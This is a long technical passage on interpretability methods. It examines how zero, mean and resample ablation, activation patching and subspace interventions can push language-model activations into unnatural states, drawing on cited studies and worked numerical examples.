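Resample ablation avoids impossible individual values because every replacement comes from a real run. But the rest of the network is still processing the original input, and the replacement may be inconsistent with that input.

Suppose two heads each output −1 or 1 with equal probability and always agree, so the only natural states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). On an input where both output 1, a researcher replaces the first head's output with its output on a randomly chosen input. Half the time the replacement is also 1 and nothing changes. Otherwise the state becomes (−1, 1), which never occurs naturally, although each value is common on its own.

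This is the counterpart of SHAP's hybrid inputs, because resampling, like marginal sampling, draws new values independently of those left in place. If we relabel −1 as 0, the two heads match the paired features in the previous section's three-function example. Two versions of the later layers could likewise produce the same outputs on every natural activation but give the first head completely different ablation scores.

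Resampling can produce a state further from the natural ones than mean ablation does. In this example, mean ablation always gives (0, 1), an unnatural state at distance 1 from the natural state (1, 1). Resampling gives a natural state half of the time, but otherwise gives (−1, 1), which is at distance 2 from both natural states. A later neuron that fires only when the two heads differ by more than 1 would not fire under mean ablation but would fire in half of the resampled runs.

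Heads in a real network will rarely agree perfectly. If they agreed on 90% of inputs, all the states created by resampling would also occur naturally, but resampling would raise the rate of disagreement from 10% to 50%.

Heimersheim and Nanda use "noising" for resample ablation, which copies activations from a corrupted run into a clean one, and "denoising" for copying clean activations into a corrupted run. Both produce hybrid states, with part taken from one input and the rest from another. In path patching, which they also describe, a replacement affects only one chosen later component, while the others receive the original value. That component and its neighbours then respond to different versions of the residual stream, whereas a normal run has only one.

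### The donor input

The fit between a replacement and its surroundings depends on the input that supplies it, the donor. A donor that closely resembles the original input will usually change less. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the deviations on the two inputs, the average squared change becomes

$$2V(1 - \rho).$$

For unrelated inputs $\rho$ is 0 and the change is $2V$, as in the table. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the change is $0.2V$, a fifth of the change from mean ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend pairs of similar prompts, such as "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Components that respond to political leaders in general, or that track whether the answer should be a country, have similar outputs on both prompts, so swapping those outputs changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer such pairs mainly for precision, but add that they tend to keep the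 network closer to its natural distribution than zero or mean ablation does. They don't measure this, and the advantage depends on how well the prompts match.

Causal tracing, an older technique, creates its corrupted run by adding random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, which makes the run itself unnatural. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this noise with token replacement, which swaps the important tokens for others that also make a valid prompt. They set the noise's standard deviation to three times that of the token embeddings. The variance of a noisy embedding is therefore ten times that of a real one (one part from the tokens and nine from the noise), so it typically lies about 3.2 times as far from the average embedding. It is also extremely unlikely to match the embedding of any real token.

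One of their tasks used prompts like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Over 500 prompts, adding noise to the second "John" lowered the average probability of the correct name from 0.481 to 0.129, but a noised prompt has no correct answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" also disrupts the task, and it gives an ordinary prompt whose answer, "John", can be compared with the original one. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers seldom used noise by 2024, partly because it sometimes failed to corrupt the prompt. Replacing the token makes the corrupted run natural, but copying an activation from one run into another still creates a hybrid.

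### Replacing many components at once

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory experiments, which usually replace one component at a time, from confirmatory ones, which test a proposed circuit by replacing everything outside it and checking that the behaviour survives. They advise using a wide range of prompts for confirmatory tests, so that all the relevant properties vary. These tests therefore replace the most components and take the replacement activations from the prompts least similar to the original.

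The researcher can use one donor for all the replaced components or a separate donor for each. Suppose ten heads always agree. With one donor, the replaced heads still agree with each other and can conflict only with the heads that remain. With separate donors, each replacement matches the other heads only by chance.

| Heads replaced (of 10) | Chance of a natural state, one donor | Chance of a natural state, separate donors |
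|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| 9 | 1/2 | 1/512 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/512 |

The sum that these heads write to the residual stream also changes. Without ablation, it is always +10 or −10. With ten separate donors, most of the values cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2. Each head still has a natural value, but the total is usually much closer to 0, the result of mean ablation.

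Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, can use different donor inputs for different components. The researcher states what each component computes, then replaces its output with the value from another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a head tracks only whether the subject is plural, any sentence with a plural subject can be the donor. A component that supposedly tracks something else gets a different donor, so a single run can contain activations from many inputs. The hypothesis passes the test if the model's performance is preserved.

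Causal scrubbing is partly meant to break the links between components. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe it and related methods as deliberately creating states outside the natural distribution to test whether a proposed circuit is complete and faithful. If two components must agree for the network to work, and the hypothesis omits this, performance should fall when they receive activations from different donors. A single shared donor could hide the omission by keeping the two components in agreement.

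Such a test can require many replacements even in a small model. Bhargav and Gu mention a known circuit of 26 components that performs the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. If all 26 are heads, a confirmatory test replaces the other 118. If every replacement comes from the same donor input, 3,068 of the 10,296 pairs of heads (30%) combine values from different inputs. If each replaced head has its own donor, 9,971 pairs (97%) do. Even the remaining pairs may not match a normal run, because heads in later layers recompute their outputs from a stream that the replacements have changed.

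Zero and mean ablation don't use donors, but their effects also accumulate. If each of ten heads adds a constant 2 to the stream, zeroing all ten lowers it by 20. Fixing many heads at their average outputs makes the stream more similar across inputs, so later layers receive a state that lacks most of its usual variation.

### How far an exchange can move a state

The agreeing heads are an extreme case, since each head's value determines the other's. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging values can create an unnatural state even when the dependence is much weaker.

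Suppose that two coordinates of an activation, $h_1$ and $h_2$, always satisfy $h_1^2 + h_2^2 \le r^2$. The natural states then fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The states $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. If a researcher copies the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$, the result is $(r, r)$, and its distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}.$$

This is about 41% further out than any natural state. No exchange can go further, because neither coordinate ever exceeds $r$ in size. But if the natural states are spread evenly over the disc, a random exchange leaves the disc only about 9.5% of the time.

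Resampling can move a state further from the natural states when its coordinates come from more inputs. If the natural states fill a $k$-dimensional ball of radius $r$, a state that combines coordinates from two inputs lies at most $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. If every coordinate comes from a different input, the state can be $(r, r, \dots, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{k}$ from the centre. With 16 coordinates, that is four times as far from the centre as the farthest natural state.

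More generally, a region of natural states is safe if exchanging any set of coordinates between any two of them always gives another natural state. A safe region must contain every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. To see why, suppose each value in a list $(a_1, \dots, a_d)$ occurs as the $i$-th coordinate $a_i$ of some natural state. We can build the list by starting from a natural state whose first coordinate is $a_1$, copying in $a_2$ from a state that has it, then $a_3$, and so on. Every step gives a natural state, so the final list is natural too. If the region is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, each coordinate ranges over an interval and the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

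Such boxes are the only convex regions that avoid the problem, but some regions with gaps avoid it too, so Grant and colleagues' statement that only such boxes do is too broad. If two heads each output −1 or +1 and all four combinations occur, any exchange of values gives one of the same four states. The essential condition is that any value of one coordinate can occur with any values of the others. Activations will seldom meet this condition, since they are all computed from the same input.

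The choice of coordinates matters too. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a rotation $Q$ of activation space to find a subspace whose exchange between runs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. It computes

$$\hat{h} = Q^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Q\,h_{\text{target}} + D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

where $D$ selects the rotated coordinates to copy from the source. This is resampling along new axes. If the natural states fill a tilted rectangle, a suitable rotation lines its sides up with the axes and makes exchanges safe. A disc looks the same after every rotation, so no choice of $Q$ can help.

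### How far interventions move real activations

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three interventions shifted the activations of language models.

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. They repeated an earlier experiment on how a model links each entity in a text with its attributes, using 100 contexts and four token positions in every layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct.
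- **Sparse autoencoders** are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary and then reconstruct it. They compared 2,000 reconstructions in layer 25 of the same model with 2,000 natural activations.
- **DAS** exchanges a learned subspace between runs. They took 1,000 vectors from an earlier study's model and compared them with the same number of natural ones.

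Their main measure was the earth mover's distance (EMD), the smallest average distance over which one must move the points in one sample to turn it into another. Two natural samples never match exactly, so they subtracted the distance between two natural samples:

$$\text{divergence} = \text{EMD}(\text{natural},\ \text{altered}) - \text{EMD}(\text{natural},\ \text{second natural sample}).$$

All three methods shifted the activations away from the natural distribution. The paper plots the distances as bars without printing their values, and a ranking would mean little anyway because the layers, tasks and sample sizes differ. Sparse autoencoders shifted the activations even though they were used only to reproduce each one, not to edit it deliberately. Mean-difference patching also shifted them, even though it can produce the expected behaviour with high accuracy, so a successful intervention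 doesn't show that the network stayed in a natural state. Other experiments may shift activations much further, since Grant and colleagues cite work that multiplied feature strengths by up to 15.

Ablations that shift states differently can have the same EMD. With the two agreeing heads, mean ablation of one head moves every state by 1, while resampling leaves half of the states natural and moves the rest by 2, but the EMD is 1 in both cases. Grant and colleagues therefore also used measures such as the distance from each altered activation to its nearest natural neighbour. None of these measures shows whether a departure from natural states affects the interpretation of an experiment, and the researchers stress that many departures do not.

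The measurements do not cover zero ablation, or the replacement of whole heads with averages or with values from random inputs. DAS is the closest to resample ablation, but it exchanges a subspace that training has selected for its effect on behaviour. The measurements therefore show that interventions on real models commonly take activations outside the natural distribution, but not how far the three standard ablations do so.

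## Does the choice of replacement value change the conclusion?

If unnatural states distort the results of ablation, the distortion should depend on the replacement value. Researchers can look for this by changing the replacement value while keeping the model and task fixed. The results often do change, but they can also change for reasons unrelated to unnatural states.

### A copying task under three ablations

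*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, to test whether language models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model had to predict the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, and a fifth condition mixed the bands.

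The ACDC algorithm searched for the circuits by going through the connections between components, called edges, and replacing each edge's value with its value from a corrupted prompt. If the output stayed close enough to the intact model's, ACDC discarded the edge. The corrupted prompts had random words in place of the five repeated ones, which left nothing to copy. Running three searches for each model and condition produced 75 circuits.

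The circuits differed somewhat from band to band. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences mattered by starting with the edges common to all five conditions (the "universal core") and adding the edges that ACDC had found in only one condition. All other edges stayed ablated. Edges that specialise in rare words should help more with rare words than with common ones. In the 410-million-parameter model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.450 on their own band and by 0.434 on the others, a difference of 0.016.

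Under resample ablation, this advantage was small but statistically significant in all five models (p ≤ 0.028). The researchers then repeated the test with mean and zero ablation. The advantages below are the differences between the reported gains.

| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.016 | 0.068 | −0.001 |
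| Pythia-1B | 0.028 | 0.069 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.001 |

The advantage nearly vanished under zero ablation and was not significant in any model under mean ablation (p ≥ 0.093). Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that it was probably a product of resampling and not a sign of specialised computation.

The zero-ablation results give this conclusion little support. In the three largest models, accuracy fell below 0.4%, too low to show an advantage of two percentage points. The researchers attribute the drop to activations moving off the data manifold when 71% to 95% of the edges were zeroed. In the smallest model, restoring the band-specific edges lowered accuracy on their own band by 0.115, whereas under resampling it had raised accuracy by 0.122. Only the 160-million-parameter model gives a usable comparison, and there the edges still raised accuracy by 0.127, regardless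 of band.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a similar floor effect with GPT-2 small, which solved none of the arithmetic problems in a control task even before ablation. Huang therefore recorded the log-probability of the correct answer, which can keep falling when accuracy is already zero.

In the three largest models, the advantage under mean ablation was two to four times as large as under resampling, and also larger relative to its variability. It still failed the significance test, so the test probably had less power. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added a band of very rare words, the advantage under mean ablation was positive in all three repetitions for every model, with p = 0.041 in two of them. They treat these p-values as exploratory because the observations are not independent.

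Their analysis of a second task was more careful. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. Only the 410-million-parameter model had a significant same-band advantage under resampling, 0.019, which fell to 0.002 under zero ablation and to roughly zero under mean ablation. But when the researchers compared the ablations directly, no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. They point out that an effect can be significant under one ablation and not under another even if the two effects do not differ significantly from each other. This also applies to their copying results, where they tested each ablation separately.

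The replacement value clearly changed a different result. In the 410-million-parameter model, the universal core alone answered 51% of the copying prompts correctly under resampling but at most 0.5% under mean ablation, so a researcher would call the core half sufficient or useless depending on the method. The main finding changed less. Band-specific edges helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own under resampling, and 66% to 96% as much under mean ablation.

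### Agreement between zero and mean ablation

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much closer agreement. They studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They scored components on 1,000 examples per task with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half the examples. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and another from individual MLP neurons.

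They then zeroed each circuit and measured two quantities. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses when the circuit is zeroed than when a random set of the same size and type is zeroed, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how many percentage points further performance on a task falls when its own circuit is zeroed than when another task's circuit is zeroed. Finally, they repeated the experiments with mean ablation, using averages over corrupted prompts.

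| Circuit | Correlation of accuracy losses | Necessity, zero / mean | Specificity gap, zero / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.97 | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.97 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.86 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.80 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

Zero ablation and mean ablation led to the same conclusion, that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are hardly specific to their tasks, while circuits made of neurons are. Individual figures changed more than the averages did. For example, the specificity gap for neurons chosen by EAP-IG in Llama-3.2-3B was 19.9 points under zero ablation and 32.2 under mean ablation.

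The correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is 24 components, and under EAP-IG an average of 20 to 24 of these were among the model's 26 MLP blocks. Replacing that many blocks with any constant would probably break the model. The neuron results are better evidence. Under EAP-IG, a task's circuit in the same model contained on average about 2,200 of the 240,000 neurons, so the model could still function, and the two ablations mostly reduced performance on the same tasks.

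Zero and mean ablation agreed here but diverged sharply in Pythia, and the difference seems to depend largely on how much of the network was replaced. Li and Subramani replaced only the circuit, while Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran a looser version of their test, in which every component with at least one edge in the circuit kept all its outgoing edges. With zero ablation on the same large models, accuracy was 35% to 90% in the looser version and at most 0.5% in the strict one.

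### How much the measured effects differ

The two studies above ablated many components together. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared ablations of one component at a time in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task (indirect object identification). For every attention head and MLP block, they measured how far the ablated model's predictions departed from the intact model's.

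They compared the standard ablations with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same prompt with different random names, and with optimal ablation, which uses the constant that reduces performance the least. Optimal ablation therefore gives a lower bound on the effect of any ablation whose replacement doesn't depend on the input.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal effect as a share of this ablation's effect (median component) |
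|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For a typical component, the effect was about nine times the optimal effect under zero ablation, six times under resampling and three times under mean ablation. The rankings also differed, so a researcher who picked the most important components by zeroing each one could get a noticeably different list from one who used counterfactual prompts.

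The size of the change may explain the gap between mean and resample ablation without invoking unnatural states, but it doesn't explain the other differences in the table. Li and Janson's measure is lowest when the ablation changes nothing, so for small changes it should grow with the square of the change. As the previous section showed, the average squared change is twice as large under resampling as under mean ablation, which predicts twice the effect. The medians in the table give a ratio of about $0.330/0.177 \approx 1.9$, though this is only a rough check because medians of ratios need not divide exactly. But if all inputs were equally sensitive to a change, the same approximation would make the mean the best constant, and optimal ablation would have the same effect as mean ablation instead of a third of it.

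Li and Janson attribute the excess damage to spoofing, their term for inserting false information when replacing a value. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the component conveyed about the input, so Li and Janson argue that any damage beyond that caused by optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

This argument is sound, but their account uses "spoofing" for two different effects. A replacement may make the model respond as if it had been given another ordinary prompt, for example one in which John is the giver and not the receiver. It may also combine with the remaining activations into a state that did not occur in training. Only the second effect is off-manifold harm, and we cannot tell from the excess how much of the damage comes from each.

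### Disagreement is not a test for unnatural states

Researchers often choose an ablation method assuming that only zeroing is misleading. In *Circuit Condensation*, for instance, Senthil Kumar (2026) closes edges with values from a corrupted prompt because an effect of zeroing could mean either that the edge mattered or that the resulting input was unfamiliar. However, a disagreement between ablations doesn't necessarily mean that at least one of them has gone off-manifold.

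Replacement methods can give different effects even when none of them takes the network off-manifold. Suppose a component outputs −1, 0 or 1, equally often and independently of everything else in the network, and the network's output is the square of this value. On an input where the component outputs 1, the network also outputs 1. Zero and mean ablation both replace the component's output with 0, so the network's output falls to 0 and the effect is 1. Under resampling, the network's output averages 2/3, so the effect is only 1/3. Every state in the experiment is natural, because the component normally outputs each of the inserted values and does so independently of the rest of the network.

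Agreement between replacement values does not prove that the resulting states are natural, either. The singular-or-plural switch in the previous section has a mean of 0, so zero and mean ablation are the same intervention and give the same result, even though the switch never produces a 0.

### The ablation is part of the task

*Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) argues that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. In one case, a circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays scored zero when tested with resample ablation instead of mean ablation. An average over many athletes probably preserves the fact that the answer is a sport, and it doesn't favour the wrong one. A value from another athlete's prompt may favour the wrong sport, in which case the circuit has to overcome that competing answer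 as well as produce the right one. On this view, the two scores measure performance on different tasks, so they don't contradict each other.

The Pythia experiment is a good example of this, though Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the collapse under zero ablation to off-manifold activations. Their original and corrupted prompts share their first 16 words and differ only in the last five. In these models, the activations at each position depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so all activations at the first 16 positions are identical in the two runs. Resample ablation therefore changes nothing there, even on edges outside the circuit.

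Suppose an edge matters only at the target word, where it carries information about the preceding word. Removing it under resample ablation has no effect, because the replacement equals the original value, so ACDC can discard it. Mean and zero ablation also replace values at the early positions, so the circuit loses information about the target that the discarded edges had been supplying. This could explain why the universal core does so much worse under mean ablation, whether or not the averages are unnatural.

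In the 410-million-parameter model, the full circuits were right on 96% of prompts under resampling, about 38% under mean ablation (in the version with the extra band of very rare words), and less than 0.4% under zero ablation. Zero ablation differs from mean ablation only in also removing the average activation, so the further drop from 38% must come from that. The average may carry useful information about position in the prompt, since Bayat Makou and colleagues computed it separately for each position. But later layers may also need the average simply as a constant, as in Neel Nanda's example of the head that always adds 100. This comparison is the best evidence in these studies that zero ablation does harm by removing such a constant.

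The choice of reference set may matter here too. Li and Subramani averaged over corrupted prompts from the task they were testing, which preserved the task's format. The agreement with zero ablation might have been different if they had averaged over general text.

### Compensation by later components

An ablation's measured effect includes how later components respond to it. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when a researcher ablates an important attention head, other heads can increase their contributions and make up for part of the loss. They called this the Hydra effect, and it is more generally known as self-repair. The known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small contains such heads. Three name mover heads copy the correct name to the output, and eight backup name movers do so mainly when a researcher ablates those three.

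Ablation methods can give different results if they trigger different amounts of compensation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a name mover adds 5 to the logit for "Mary", and that a backup head adds 4 if no earlier head has written a name. Zeroing the name mover lowers Mary's logit by 5, but the backup restores 4, so the measured effect is 1. If a researcher instead resamples, replacing the name mover's output with its output from a prompt about Tom, the residual stream still contains a name, so the backup stays inactive and Mary's logit falls by 5. The head therefore seems five times as important under resampling as under zeroing.

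Path patching could separate the backup's response from other causes of disagreement between the two ablations. If the replacement reaches only the final logits, the backup cannot respond and both ablations give an effect of 5. Any remaining disagreement would have another cause.

Self-repair of this kind would make the effects of zero ablation smaller than those of resampling, but Li and Janson found that they were larger for the median component. It could still affect the name movers, which are too few to have much influence on the median.

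Redundancy also affects which components a circuit search finds. Senthil Kumar trained GPT-2 small so that the same behaviour passed through fewer edges. The resulting circuit kept all three name movers but lost three of the eight backups, perhaps because heads that mainly act after an ablation rank low when the ranking is computed on an intact model. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly suggest that when several routes in their copying circuits can do the same job, small differences in the inputs may determine which one ACDC keeps.

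### Ablating the wrong thing

Two ablations can also disagree because one of them has a bug. Huang found such a bug in existing code that was meant to zero single attention heads in GPT-2 small. Each head produces a vector, and the attention layer joins these vectors end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix, $W_O$, which mixes the heads together. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's output after this multiplication. To remove one head, it should have zeroed that head's slice before the multiplication.

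The error is easy to see with two heads that each produce one number. Let the heads output 3 and 1, and let the matrix add them for the first output channel and subtract the second from the first for the other:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Removing the first head correctly means replacing its output of 3 with 0, which gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first output channel instead gives (0, 2), which the layer would normally produce if the heads had output 1 and −1. The faulty ablation has therefore, in effect, changed both heads' outputs without removing either head.

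Huang compared the two versions on a short copying task, measuring each head's effect as the drop in log-probability. Across all 144 heads, the faulty and corrected effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and no head was in the top five of both rankings. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001.

Both versions replace values with zero, so the replacement value cannot be the cause of their disagreement. The disagreement is also more severe than the one Li and Janson found between zero and counterfactual ablation. Their rank correlation was 0.590 and Huang's corresponding figure is 0.110, though the tasks and measures differ. A researcher who compared a faulty zero ablation with a correct mean ablation could easily blame the disagreement on unnatural activations.

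A common check would miss this error. Senthil Kumar verified that the heads' separate contributions add up to each attention layer's output, which is a sensible test of completeness, but slices of the mixed output also add up to the whole. In the example, (4, 0) and (0, 2) sum to (4, 2). Huang's code tests that the ablation zeroes exactly the requested head's slice before the multiplication and leaves the other slices unchanged. Comparing several replacement values does not replace this test, because if the same faulty code inserts zeros, averages and resampled values, the results may agree and still describe the wrong part of the network.

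## When does an unnatural state give a false account of the mechanism?

A researcher can put a network in an unnatural state and still reach a correct conclusion. Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural distribution harmless to a claim if it doesn't affect the computation the claim describes. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim, so they offer no general rule for telling the two kinds apart.

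### Changes that later layers ignore

The simplest harmless case comes from linear algebra. Suppose the next step in the network multiplies the activations $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. The null space of $W$ is the set of changes that this multiplication cancels:

$$\mathcal{N}(W) = \{v : Wv = 0\}.$$

If $v$ is in the null space of $W$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$, so adding $v$ cannot affect anything after the multiplication. For example, if $W$ adds two activations, changing them from (2, 3) to (3, 2) leaves the sum at 5, even if (3, 2) never occurs naturally. A claim about the sum is therefore safe, but a claim about how much each activation contributes to it may be wrong, because both contributions have changed.

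Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later computation $\psi$, such as all the remaining layers together. The behavioural null space for a set of states $X$ is

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for every } x \in X\}.$$

Suppose that later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate $b$, and that $b$ is 3 when another coordinate $a$ is high and 1 when $a$ is low. Copying $b = 1$ into a state with high $a$ creates a combination that never occurs, but the output stays the same because $b$ is still positive. This change subtracts 2 from $b$. Subtracting 2 in a state with low $a$ would turn $b$ from 1 to −1 and could alter the output. The change is therefore in the behavioural null space if $X$ contains only states with high $a$, but not if it contains all states.

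A researcher may push a network along a supposedly null direction to check that the output doesn't change. The resulting state is unnatural, but the claim being tested is about what happens in such states.

### A flip through a neuron that no natural state uses

For the pernicious case, Grant and colleagues built a tiny network by hand. Four activations feed three ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged:

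$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}
$$

The score is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is $\delta = [0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5]$, and mean-difference patching adds $\delta$ to a B state to turn it into an A state.

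| State | Activations | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + $\delta$ | [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + $\delta$ | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of A1 and A2 | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

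The patch turns both B states into A, so it works perfectly if judged by its outputs. But B1 flips entirely through $u_3$, which is inactive in all four natural states. Deleting $u_3$ would leave every natural score unchanged but stop the patch from flipping B1. This is the same ambiguity as in the three functions that agreed on all real data. We therefore can't use the result for B1 to learn how the network normally recognizes an A.

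Grant and colleagues write that the patch crosses the decision boundary only by activating an off-manifold circuit, but this is true only of B1. The patch flips B2 through $u_1$, the neuron that also identifies A1, and leaves all three neurons with exactly the values they have for A1. Any layer that reads only these neurons therefore receives a natural input. The patched state is still unnatural, but its difference from A1 doesn't affect anything computed from the neurons. So the same patch is pernicious for B1 but harmless for B2, at least for claims about later layers.

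### Why projecting onto an average can mislead

To check their interpretation, Grant and colleagues project the patched state onto the convex hull of class A, which is the set of all weighted averages of natural A states. The effect disappears, and they take this as confirmation that the departure from natural states caused it.

In this network, the convex hull is the line segment between A1 and A2, whose points have the form $[a, 1-a, 1, 0]$ with $a$ between 0 and 1. Both patched states project to the midpoint, $a = 0.5$, which is the class-A mean. This mean scores 0 in the table, so the network doesn't classify it as an A.

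The reason has nothing to do with the patch. A1 is far enough above the threshold of $u_1$ to activate it, and A2 is far enough above the threshold of $u_2$, but their average only just reaches both thresholds and activates neither neuron. Along the segment, the score is

$$s(a) = \begin{cases} 0.5 - a & \text{if } a \le 0.5 \\ 0.5a - 0.25 & \text{if } a > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

The projection lands on the midpoint, the only point on the segment with a score of zero. The check also removes the effect on B2, even though B2 had flipped through a neuron that natural A states use. So if an effect disappears after projection, that doesn't show that an unnatural state produced it.

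Replacing the patched state with the nearest natural A state wouldn't show what caused the effect either. A1 and A2 are equally close, and the network classifies both as A, so the effect would remain regardless of its cause. A more useful control is to run the network on the class average before projecting anything. If the network already fails on the average, a failure after projection is uninformative.

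Mean ablation can mislead in the same way, as with the singular-or-plural switch. If a researcher replaces A1 and A2 with their average to remove the difference between them, the network outputs B. This suggests that its decision depends on that difference, although either state is enough for class A. For a sum of ReLU neurons, the score of an average is never higher than the average of the scores, so here averaging can only hide a mechanism. If a later layer gave some neurons negative weights, averaging could also raise the output and make a mechanism seem to exist where there is none.

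### Changes that show only in another context

An intervention can also look clean in every test a researcher runs and still have left the network in a condition that matters elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. To illustrate it, they add a third class, C, and a number $c$ that comes from the surrounding context:

$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + c - 1.$$

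The network outputs the class with the highest score, and ties go to the earlier letter. For B1 + $\delta$, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are both 0.25 and $y_C$ is $c - 0.5$. The network outputs A, as intended, if $c$ is 0, but it outputs C once $c$ exceeds 0.75.

In natural states $u_3$ is zero, so C can beat B's 0.25 only if $c$ is above 1.25. (Grant and colleagues give a more cautious limit of 1, above which $y_C$ is positive.) When $c$ is between 0.75 and 1.25, the patched network outputs a class that no natural state would produce in that context. B2 + $\delta$ behaves just like A1 whatever the value of $c$. A researcher who tested only contexts with a low $c$ would see the same successful switch from B to A in both cases. Ruling out such changes would require testing every context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible.

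### Makelov, Lange and Nanda's subspace illusion

These examples use weights that someone chose to make a point. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a similar problem arises in trained language models when researchers exchange a single direction instead of a whole component. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the DAS exchange reduces to

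$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{target}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{target}})\,v.$$

Exchanging the activations' components along $v$ between two inputs changes the output as intended only if the components differ and the output responds to changes along $v$. Makelov and colleagues point out that these two properties can come from unrelated directions. A disconnected direction varies with the input but lies in the null space of everything that follows. A dormant direction can affect the output but hardly varies on natural inputs. Exchanging the component along either one alone does nothing. If $v$ combines them, the inputs differ along $v$ because of the disconnected part, so the exchange also changes the activations along the dormant part, which can change the output.

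*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* gives an example of a network that copies a number $x$. Its hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The number reaches the output through $h_3$, while $h_1$ is disconnected from the output and $h_2$ is dormant. Suppose $x$ is 1 and we replace part of the hidden state with its value from a run where $x$ is 5. Replacing $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Replacing the component along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Judging by the output, this direction seems to store the number as well as $h_3$ does, but the effect comes from setting $h_2$ to 2, when it is 0 for every natural input.

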